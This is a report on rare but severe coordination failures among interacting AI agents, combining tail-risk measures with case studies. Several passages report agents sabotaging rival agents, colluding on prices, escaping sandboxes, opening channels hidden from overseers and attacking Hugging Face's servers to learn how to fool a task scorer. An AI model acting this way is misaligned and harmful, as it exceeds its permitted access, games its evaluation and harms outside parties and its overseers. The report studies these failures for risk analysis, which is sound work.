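# Rare but severe coordination failures among interacting AI agents

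## What is a rare but severe coordination failure?

An AI agent is an AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, usually to reach a goal someone has set. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the kind that organisations now deploy as a large language model joined to software that gives it tools, a memory and ways to send messages. A fleet is a group of agents that affect one another through messages, a shared resource or a shared environment. A fleet-run is one complete episode of the whole fleet at work.

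A coordination failure is a bad joint outcome that arises from how the agents' actions combine. Many such failures are frequent and do little harm. Others are rare but severe, as when a fleet of agents works well for thousands of runs and then suffers a large loss in a single run.

In early 2026, Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he set 16 copies of the company's model Claude to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. All the agents worked on one repository, the shared store of a project's files and their history. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file into a common folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the later one to pick another. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced a working compiler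 of 100,000 lines.

The arrangement worked well for a long list of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. Then the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, which is one very large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have. Carlini solved this with a new test harness that used an existing compiler for most of the kernel's files, which gave each agent different bugs to fix. The failure only wasted some work, but it has three features that matter later in this report: the agents had been working well, the task changed, and all sixteen stalled at once.

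### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts bad joint outcomes by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how closely the agents' goals align.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal and still get in each other's way, as Carlini's did. To demonstrate this, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American driving convention of moving right to let an ambulance through, and another on the Indian convention of moving left. Although both models had the same goal and each followed a sound rule, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Agents can also clash because they behave identically. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at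 the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) with the same name.

Conflict, in this scheme, requires goals that differ but partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues apply the word to any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making the others worse off, including wars, lawsuits and an overfished lake. This excludes agents with wholly opposed goals, because one can gain only if another loses. Anthropic staged a conflict by telling three agents to migrate the same software, each to a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that killed competing processes in a loop, and planted code disguised as a rival's. Any one of the three migrations would have served the users better than an endless fight over the server. With Mythos 5, a recent model,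 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. But the stronger models often locked their rivals out before negotiating.

Collusion is cooperation that the operators, or the public, do not want. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Collusion can also happen outside a market. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face through a message board that OpenAI had never sanctioned.

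The boundaries between these categories are blurry. For example, two coding agents may serve developers who have never met and whose requests look incompatible, although one careful solution would satisfy both. This case falls somewhere between miscoordination and conflict. Hammond and colleagues treat failures caused by simple incompetence or security holes separately, under their risk factors. The categories matter when choosing a remedy. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination, whereas more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse. A message channel would have helped the drivers coordinate, but it also helped the price-fixers collude.

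### Frequency, severity and the tail

The categories above describe how agents fail but not how much harm results, so they do not separate a nuisance, such as a duplicated branch name, from a possible disaster, such as a hijacked server. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish a failure mode, which is the mechanism by which a system can fail, from a risk, which also includes the probability and severity of the consequences.

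Frequency is how often a failure happens per unit of exposure, for example per fleet-run. Severity is the size of the loss in one fleet-run, in a stated unit such as money, hours of outage or number of agents involved. The choice of unit matters because some harms, such as a leak of private data and a day's outage, have no natural common unit. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which applies banking risk measures to AI agents, represents the harm of each episode as a vector with a separate entry for each type of harm. A single unit is enough for what follows.

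Write $L$ for the loss in one fleet-run. The exceedance curve gives, for each level of loss $x$, the probability that a run loses at least that much:

$$G(x) = P(L \ge x).$$

The curve falls as $x$ grows, and the area under it equals the average loss. Its far right-hand end describes the tail of the loss distribution, which contains the rare, very large losses. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) plots almost the same curve for agent workflows but swaps the axes, so tail probability is on the horizontal axis and the cost threshold is on the vertical axis. The costs come from a risk scorer that rates each step, so the curves show how risky the steps looked to the scorer rather than actual losses.

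The whole exceedance curve matters because two fleets can have the same average loss but very different chances of a severe one. Imaginary Fleet A loses 1 unit in every run, while imaginary Fleet B loses 100,000 units in one run out of 100,000 and nothing in the rest. Both lose 1 unit per run on average. Fleet A's curve is at 1 up to a loss of 1 unit and then drops to zero, while Fleet B's stays at 0.00001 up to a loss of 100,000 units.

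Expected shortfall, also called CVaR, puts a number on that difference. It is the average loss in a stated worst fraction $\alpha$ of fleet-runs:

$$ES_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q(u)\,du,$$

where $q(u)$ is the highest loss that at least a fraction $u$ of runs reach. Take the worst 0.1% of runs. Out of 100,000 runs by Fleet B, that means 100 runs, of which one loses 100,000 units and 99 lose nothing, so the average is 1,000. For Fleet A it is 1.

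The definition comes from finance, and its details matter most for all-or-nothing losses like Fleet B's. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compared it with two similar measures. Value-at-risk is the largest loss that remains after setting aside the worst fraction of cases. Tail conditional expectation is the average loss over all cases at least that bad. For Fleet B, value-at-risk at 0.1% is zero, and every run is at least as bad as zero, so tail conditional expectation averages all the runs.

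| Measure, in units of loss | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Average per fleet-run | 1 | 1 |
| Value-at-risk, worst 0.1% | 1 | 0 |
| Tail conditional expectation, worst 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 1 | 100 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.001% | 1 | 100,000 |

Value-at-risk wrongly ranks Fleet B as safer. Expected shortfall ranks the fleets correctly, but its size depends heavily on the fraction of worst runs being averaged, and no run of Fleet B ever loses 1,000 units. An expected shortfall is therefore close to meaningless unless that fraction is stated, and the full exceedance curve is better still when available.

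Acerbi and Tasche also prove that the expected shortfall of two combined losses never exceeds the sum of the separate expected shortfalls, which is useful to operators of several fleets. Value-at-risk can exceed that sum. Suppose two independent fleets each have a 0.06% chance of losing 100 units. At the 0.1% level, each has a value-at-risk of zero, but the chance that at least one fails is about 0.12%, so the pair has a value-at-risk of 100. Their expected shortfalls are 60 each and about 100 together. The guarantee assumes that the combined loss is the sum of the separate losses. It doesn't apply when the combination creates a loss that neither part has alone, as is normal inside a fleet.

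### Rare per what?

At 10,000 fleet-runs a day, Fleet B's one-in-100,000 disaster happens once every ten days on average. If the runs are independent, about 37% of ten-day periods have no disaster and about 26% have two or more.

The word "rare" needs a denominator. If Fleet B has 20 agents and each sends 50 messages per run, the same disaster happens once in 100 million messages, once in 2 million agent-runs (one agent's part in one fleet-run), once in 100,000 fleet-runs, and 36 or 37 times a year. These figures are all correct, but a reader who sees only the per-message figure will judge the danger very differently from one who sees the yearly count. Carlini's compiler project can likewise be counted as one fleet-run, sixteen agents or nearly 2,000 sessions.

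In real data, the rate of overlap also depends on whether one counts pull requests (proposed code changes) or repositories. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier counts of how often coding agents work side by side. Of 33,596 pull requests from agents, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's, but only 40.2% of the 2,807 repositories involved had any such overlap.

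It usually makes sense to count fleet failures per fleet-run, because the loss belongs to the fleet as a whole. A per-message rate can also lead to bad extrapolations to larger fleets. Twenty agents form 190 pairs and forty form 780, so doubling the fleet roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide, and the failure rate may well more than double.

### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

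Single-agent tests measure how often each agent fails, but the fleet's exceedance curve also depends on how often agents fail together, so it can't be calculated from those tests alone. Suppose two agents each fail in 1 run out of 100, on a job where only a double failure causes a large loss. If the failures are independent, that loss happens once in 10,000 runs. If the same flaw causes both agents' failures, it happens once in 100. If the agents never fail on the same inputs, it never happens.

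A fleet of agents can fail even when no single agent does. Xia, Wu and Park (2026) give an example in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, involving a shop's price database. One agent adds a cache, a quick-access copy of recent prices, and changes the existing update function to clear the cache whenever a price changes. Another agent, working from the old code, adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. Each change is correct on its own, and the version-control software merges them without reporting a conflict because they touch different lines. But the bulk update doesn't clear the cache, so when it lowers a cached price from 100 to 80, customers still see 100.

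Xia and colleagues measured such cases by running the same tests on each change alone and on the merged code, counting only tests that passed alone but failed after the merge. On tasks built so that one change altered something the other relied on, 105 of 108 runs failed in this way. On pairs of changes from the real history of Django, a web framework, 1 run in 834 did. Human review had probably already removed most incompatibilities from that history. Xia and colleagues caution that neither number estimates how often unreviewed agents break each other's work. The constructed tasks do show that changes that pass all their tests separately can still fail almost every time they are merged.

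Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, found a similar result with pairs of requests that conflict in the same code but can both be satisfied. One developer might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization, while another wants the option of descending order. A single agent given both requests satisfied both in 62% of cases. Two agents with one request each, unaware of each other, did so in 16%, although each generally passed its own tests. Telling the agents about each other did not help significantly, and letting them exchange messages closed only a small part of the gap.

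These are frequent, low-stakes failures between two agents, so they are not direct evidence about rare, severe failures in a large fleet. They do rule out the shortcut. Testing every pair would not make it work either, because a failure may need three or more changes at once even where every pair works, as Xia and colleagues point out, and 20 agents already make 1,140 possible trios.

Reid and colleagues state the principle more broadly: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) goes further, claiming that even perfect alignment of each agent (a match between its goals and its operator's) cannot prevent group failure once feedback and collective incentives dominate. This is a hypothesis, and the coding results support it only modestly. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Anderson makes a narrower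 point that is easier to accept. He argues that testing one agent might in theory bring out the same bad act, but cannot show how a whole swarm would develop from there.

### How small faults become large losses

Three kinds of failure can cause fleet-wide losses, whether or not the agents share a goal. In a common-cause failure, several agents fail together because they share a flaw, an input or a dependency. In a cascade, one agent's error or action sets off a chain of others. In a metastable failure, a bad state sustains itself after the disturbance that caused it has gone. For example, retries can keep a queue full long after the original surge.

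Terms vary across the literature. Anderson uses "spread" both for ideas that pass from agent to agent and for something in a shared environment that affects many agents at once. The second is a common cause in this report's terms. Real cases can also belong to more than one family. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They settled on the same tactic, running programs that polled the queue 30 times a second, and each agent's polling made it harder for the others to get jobs through. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117.

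## What have such failures looked like in practice?

Severe coordination failures have also happened outside experiments. Of the four cases below, the first involved language-model agents, the third involved self-driving cars, and the second and fourth involved simpler programs that follow fixed rules. The simpler programs are still worth studying because their operators and regulators reconstructed events almost minute by minute.

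### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

Before releasing a model, OpenAI measures how well it can hack. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a string of data, the flag, as proof. The agents run in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and OpenAI intended each of them to work alone. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises, report that the company launched tens of thousands of agents starting on July 7. The great majority never appeared on the message board through which the failure spread.

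OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for these tests to see the models' full ability. The filters that block hacking in its public products were off, and the monitors that read models' reasoning did not cover these runs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a test the company built afterwards showed that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. If that figure is even roughly right, the incident is a poor guide to how often deployed agents would behave this way.

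Tasks that may have had no solution triggered the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. The agents that drove the incident also used an unusually large amount of reasoning on their tasks, and some could run for days.

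On July 8, agents that were stuck got around their isolation and began asking one another for help. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there, and within six hours 76 had. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11, so part of the growth reflects new arrivals rather than faster spread. Any branching model of the episode would have to account for this.

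The agents pooled their work. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to that agent. The agents also interfered with each other. One complained that another's programs were blocking its queue and that requests to pause had no effect.

The turn against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much faster. Early on July 11 one agent announced a first success against the company's servers, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack climbed from about 20% to over 90%. The rush peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. UTC. Wijk and colleagues base the figure of over 90% on 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of these may have taken part only briefly. In all, about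 700 agents joined the attack.

It is less clear how far the agents persuaded one another. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour, though they did not check its labels closely. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the program that would score their tasks, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. This suggests that most agents joined because they shared a motive, not because they were following others. But OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to attack an outside company, then proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few agents declined to take part. Anderson adds that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so those on it may have been easy to sway. The 90% figure therefore describes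 a self-selected group, and it would be a mistake to apply it to agents in general.

The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags. Some had inferred this from the published paper on ExploitGym, and the idea spread on the board. Most already had the right flag by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool the check. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack could not have raised any agent's score. The incident was partly a common-cause failure, because many agents had hopeless tasks and the same false belief, and partly a cascade, because one agent's discovery prompted hundreds of others to act.

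Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. The company locked away the model mainly responsible and paused part of its training programme. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

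The attack ended without OpenAI's intervention. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, the day agents gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The company then began stopping the test runs, and it traced the link to Hugging Face the next day.

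A similar board had formed before. Agents in training began leaving notes for one another in May, and an internal team noticed some of the notes late that month. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert identified an improvised message board but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 4, the agents' activity brought down a shared internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to clear the board. On July 8, the agents made two new boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the second did not know about the first.

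This is evidence against treating the event as a single piece of bad luck. The boards were not independent trials, since the main model was training while the first one existed. But Anderson notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across supposedly separate runs, through public code repositories, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. Unsanctioned channels between agents seem to form fairly easily under such conditions. An attack by hundreds of agents on one outside company is much rarer, and there is only one case here.

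### The AWS outage, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power to other companies. Its database service, DynamoDB, depends on DNS, the internet's address book, to direct customers' programs to working machines. The service has hundreds of thousands of DNS entries, and two kinds of program keep them current. A Planner regularly produces a new plan of addresses. Three copies of an Enactor apply the latest plan, each running in a separate data-centre zone for resilience. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes this process as normally quick and effective.

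Shortly before midnight Pacific time on October 19, one Enactor ran into unusually long delays. It had already checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. During the delays, the Planner issued many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to every address. The second Enactor then started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans that are long out of date. At about the same time, the slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one, relying on a check that was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now live. This left DynamoDB's main address for the region pointing to no machines, and the automation could not repair it.

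Every part of this arrangement was a sensible precaution, but the redundancy AWS added for safety also made this failure possible, because the race required more than one Enactor.

Engineers restored the DNS entries by hand at 2:25 AM, two hours and 37 minutes after the failure, but the disruption continued until 2:20 PM. Roughly four-fifths of the disruption, which lasted about 14 and a half hours, came after they had fixed the original fault.

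The reason was that other systems depended on the database. One of them manages the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines, and it must keep renewing a lease on each server. While the database was down, the leases ran out. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue, as in the metastable failures described earlier. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 AM engineers began limiting new work and restarting the system's machines a few at a time, which cleared the queues. The recovery then created a backlog of network updates, so automatic health checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived and took healthy equipment out of service.

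The fault occurred in Virginia but affected customers far away. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was out for hours. AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

### Waymo's stalled cars, December 2025

Waymo runs driverless taxis in San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a person in a remote office and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted this procedure out of caution in its early days and that the procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. Even on the day of the failure, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions.

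On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026), in a filing to its state regulator, reports that from about 5 PM its cars' requests for human confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Each request was reasonable, but all the cars depended on the same pool of people to answer. Some cars waited at junctions, which added to the congestion, and in places they blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

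Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars operated in the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that people had to move more than 60 cars manually. The total of 1,593 somewhat overstates the failure because it includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers. Waymo gives no comparable count for a normal Saturday.

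*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. A stalled car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41. The overload also affected Waymo's hotline for first responders, which the city needed to get the cars moved. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

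The two accounts differ on when the trouble began. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 PM found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it, though the blockage may have had nothing to do with a dark signal.

Waymo had started returning cars to the depot at about 3 PM because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5:55 PM it suspended its taxi service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back. The suspension did not clear the cars that were already stuck, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 PM. Service resumed the next day in most areas. Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden surges in requests and a way to notify the whole fleet of a blackout, so that cars send fewer requests for help.

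A smaller failure had provided a warning here too. On June 8, 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers made five calls to the same hotline, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. SFMTA says Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The oldest case is the US stock market crash of May 6, 2010. Trading programs had long bought and sold alongside people in that market without disaster. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. The main share indices had already fallen more than 4% that day before the crash began, according to the summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

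Regulators believed that one very large order triggered the 2010 flash crash. A mutual fund used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program based its selling pace on the trading volume of the previous minute, "without regard to price or time" (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). As ordinary buyers ran short, high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, began trading the same contracts back and forth among themselves.

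During the flash crash, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to regulators' figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Their trading made up about 49% of the volume in those 14 seconds. High volume normally means that a market can absorb a large sale, but a program that sold in proportion to volume could not distinguish this trading from real demand. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

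In the 2010 flash crash, the E-Mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The fall spread to many of the almost 8,000 shares and funds that traded that day, some of which dropped by 15%. After the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, prices rebounded almost as fast as they had fallen. The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its worst and closed 348 points lower, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

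Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported soon afterwards that some in the industry doubted this explanation, in particular whether the circular trading mattered as much as the regulators thought. The size and speed of the fall are undisputed, but the cause is less settled than in the AWS case, where one company ran all the programs and could trace each step.

### From cases to rates

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a route to failure exists. The October 2025 failure showed that three redundant Enactors with a check for old plans can still erase a live address, and anyone who runs a similar system can now look for the same flaw. How much a case proves about the route depends on the records. Wijk and colleagues had some 1,300 transcripts, most very long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They found a number of mistakes in the agents' work and expect that others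 remain.

Cases say very little about how often a fleet will fail, because people choose which ones to write up, largely by their severity. AWS commits itself to a public summary only when an event has broad and significant effects on customers. Suppose, to simplify, that operators publish every loss of at least $u$ and none below it. In the notation of the exceedance curve, published cases can then reveal only

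$$P(L \ge x \mid L \ge u) = \frac{G(x)}{G(u)},$$

the chance that a failure is very bad given that it was bad enough to publish. The rate of publishable failures, $G(u)$, cancels out.

One hypothetical fleet of agents has a failure severe enough to publish in 1 run out of 1,000, and another has one in 1 run out of a million. In both, a tenth of those failures are at least ten times as severe as the threshold for publication. Their case files would show the same mix of severities, although the first fleet fails a thousand times as often. Readers could learn this from the number of cases only if they also knew how many runs each fleet had made, and runs without failures are rarely written up. For the Hugging Face incident, the number of comparable test runs in which nothing happened is missing. The terms that Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI also did not cover whether the incident was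 part of a wider pattern.

What gets published depends partly on what operators are willing to disclose, not just on a fixed threshold. At a hearing in January 2026, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled and called the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the figure three weeks later, but SFMTA still had no access to the location and length of each stop. The city's own count is certainly too low, since its staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their work might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

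The same selection applies to warning signs. The message boards of May and June 2026 and the fruitless hotline calls of June 2025 look ominous now because a severe failure followed each of them. There may have been many other improvised boards and unanswered calls after which nothing went wrong, but nobody had a reason to write those up. An operator therefore can't use these cases to estimate how much such a sign raises the chance of a disaster.

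## Why do many agents fail at the same moment?

Carlini's sixteen agents all stalled on the same bug, and Waymo's cars all waited for answers from the same office. Both were common-cause failures, which come from something the agents share and don't require one agent to mislead another.

Language-model agents can fail at the same moment because of what they share. If they run on the same model, an input that confuses one will probably confuse the rest. A mistake in a shared prompt (the standing instructions an operator writes) reaches every agent that uses it. Agents may also call the same tool or read the same web page. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give as examples a faulty model update and a universal prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants where agents will read and obey it. Anderson points out that an AI company's agents may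 all work in one code repository, where a single misleading feature could change how many of them behave at once.

### One hundred agents and a shared trigger

Suppose a fleet has 100 agents and each fails in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least 50 agents fail in the same run is

$$\sum_{k=50}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.01^{k}\,0.99^{100-k}\approx 6\times 10^{-72},$$

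or about 6 in $10^{72}$. For practical purposes, it never happens.

Now suppose that in 1 run out of 1,000 a shared trigger, such as a bad update, affects every agent, and each agent then fails with probability 0.9. To keep the average at 1%, each agent's failure probability in the other runs must be $(0.01-0.001\times 0.9)/0.999$, or about 0.91%. When the trigger occurs, about 90 agents fail, so the chance of losing at least half the fleet is about 1 in 1,000. Each agent still fails in 1% of runs, so testing a single agent could not distinguish the two fleets.

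The general rule is simple. Let $Q$ be the probability that an agent fails in a given run. It is the same for every agent in that run but varies between runs, and for a given $Q$ the agents fail independently. In a fleet of $n$ agents, the fraction $F$ that fails then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(F)=\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\frac{E[Q(1-Q)]}{n}.$$

The second term comes from the agents' individual luck and shrinks to zero as the fleet grows. The first term does not depend on $n$, so the variance of the failed fraction tends to $\mathrm{Var}(Q)$. If the agents are independent, $Q$ is always 1% and $\mathrm{Var}(Q)$ is zero, so almost exactly 1% of a large fleet fails in every run. With the trigger, the failed fraction varies almost as much in a fleet of a million agents as in a fleet of a hundred.

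| | Independent agents | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of agents that fail | 1% | 1% |
| Runs in which no agent fails (100 agents) | 36.6% | 40.0% |
| Chance that at least 50 of 100 fail | 6 in $10^{72}$ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Standard deviation of the failed share, 100 agents | 1.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Standard deviation of the failed share, 10,000 agents | 0.1 points | 2.8 points |

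The fleet with the trigger has more runs without any failure, so on most days it looks like the better one.

The correlation between two agents' failures is $\rho=\mathrm{Var}(Q)/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the average failure rate. In the example it is only 0.08, which few people would find alarming. The correlation also doesn't determine how likely it is that many agents fail together. In a third fleet, the trigger comes once in 100 runs and makes each agent fail with probability 0.29, while the failure rate in other runs is 0.72%. This fleet has the same 1% average failure rate and the same correlation of 0.08, but its chance of losing at least 50 agents is about 1 in 12 million.

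### A floor that fleet size does not remove

Nagaraj and Lee, two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, prove a similar result for expected shortfall. They write the loss that agent $k$ causes as

$$L_k = a_k M B+\xi_k .$$

Here $B$ is 1 if a shared shock occurs, which has probability $p_s$, and 0 otherwise. $M$ is the size of the shock, $a_k$ is the agent's exposure to it, and $\xi_k$ is the agent's own loss. The theorem assumes that the agents' own losses are independent of one another and of the shock, and that they all have the same distribution, with mean $\mu$ and finite variance. It also assumes that the exposures average 1 in a large fleet and that $p_s$ is no greater than $\alpha$, the worst fraction of runs that the expected shortfall covers. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent then tends to

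$$\mu+\frac{M p_s}{\alpha},$$

while the ordinary average loss is only $\mu+Mp_s$.

In the proof, averaging over many agents turns their individual losses into the constant $\mu$ but does not reduce the shock. The worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs includes every run with a shock, and those runs make up a share $p_s/\alpha$ of that fraction, however many agents there are.

Nagaraj and Lee illustrate the floor with a shock of size 1 that occurs in 3% of runs and agents whose own losses average 0.15. The average loss is 0.18, but the expected shortfall over the worst 5% of runs tends to 0.75 as the fleet grows. Their simulation of fleets of up to 2,048 agents settled at 0.752, which confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real fleets. They say their parameters are illustrative and that calibrating them is an unsolved problem. By the same reasoning, for the trigger in the 100-agent example,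 an average of 9.8% of a very large fleet fails in the worst 1% of runs.

The theorem therefore shows that a floor exists wherever there is a shared shock, but not how high it is for any actual fleet. The floor applies to the average loss per agent, but the total loss in a shock still grows with the size of the fleet, so a floor that looks modest per agent may add up to a very large sum.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

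A shared model is an obvious common cause of failure, but agents can fail together even without sharing a model. The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several people separately write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The hope is that the versions will fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random test cases. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than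 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when their individual failure rates imply about 126 such cases under independence, and on two cases eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a line, more than one student missed one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had refined after an earlier experiment. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, but they did not reject the method, and they limited their conclusion to this one application.

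Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how this could happen. Imagine the whole population of programs that people might write to a given specification, and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them that fail on input $x$. If two programs come independently from that population and face the same random input $X$, then

$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta(X)^2]=p^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta(X)).$$

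In the shared-factor model, the shared factor here is a hard input, which can make many programs fail together. Their failures are independent only if every input is equally hard, which is rarely plausible. Programs can fail together in this way even if they share no code and their developers have never met.

Correlated failures can make redundancy much less effective. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a single program fails on 2 inputs out of 10,000 on average. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With their assumed spread of hard inputs, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. On any input where more than half the population of programs fails, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

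In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Programs shared failures even when they were written in different languages or by different agent systems. Ron and colleagues traced many of these shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

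Majority voting among three programs still cut failures by about a factor of three, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average trio would have failed only about 0.3 times, a reduction of more than a thousandfold.

### How often do different language models make the same error?

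In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this pattern holds, progress in AI will lower each agent's failure rate but, in one respect, make fleets more prone to common-cause failure.

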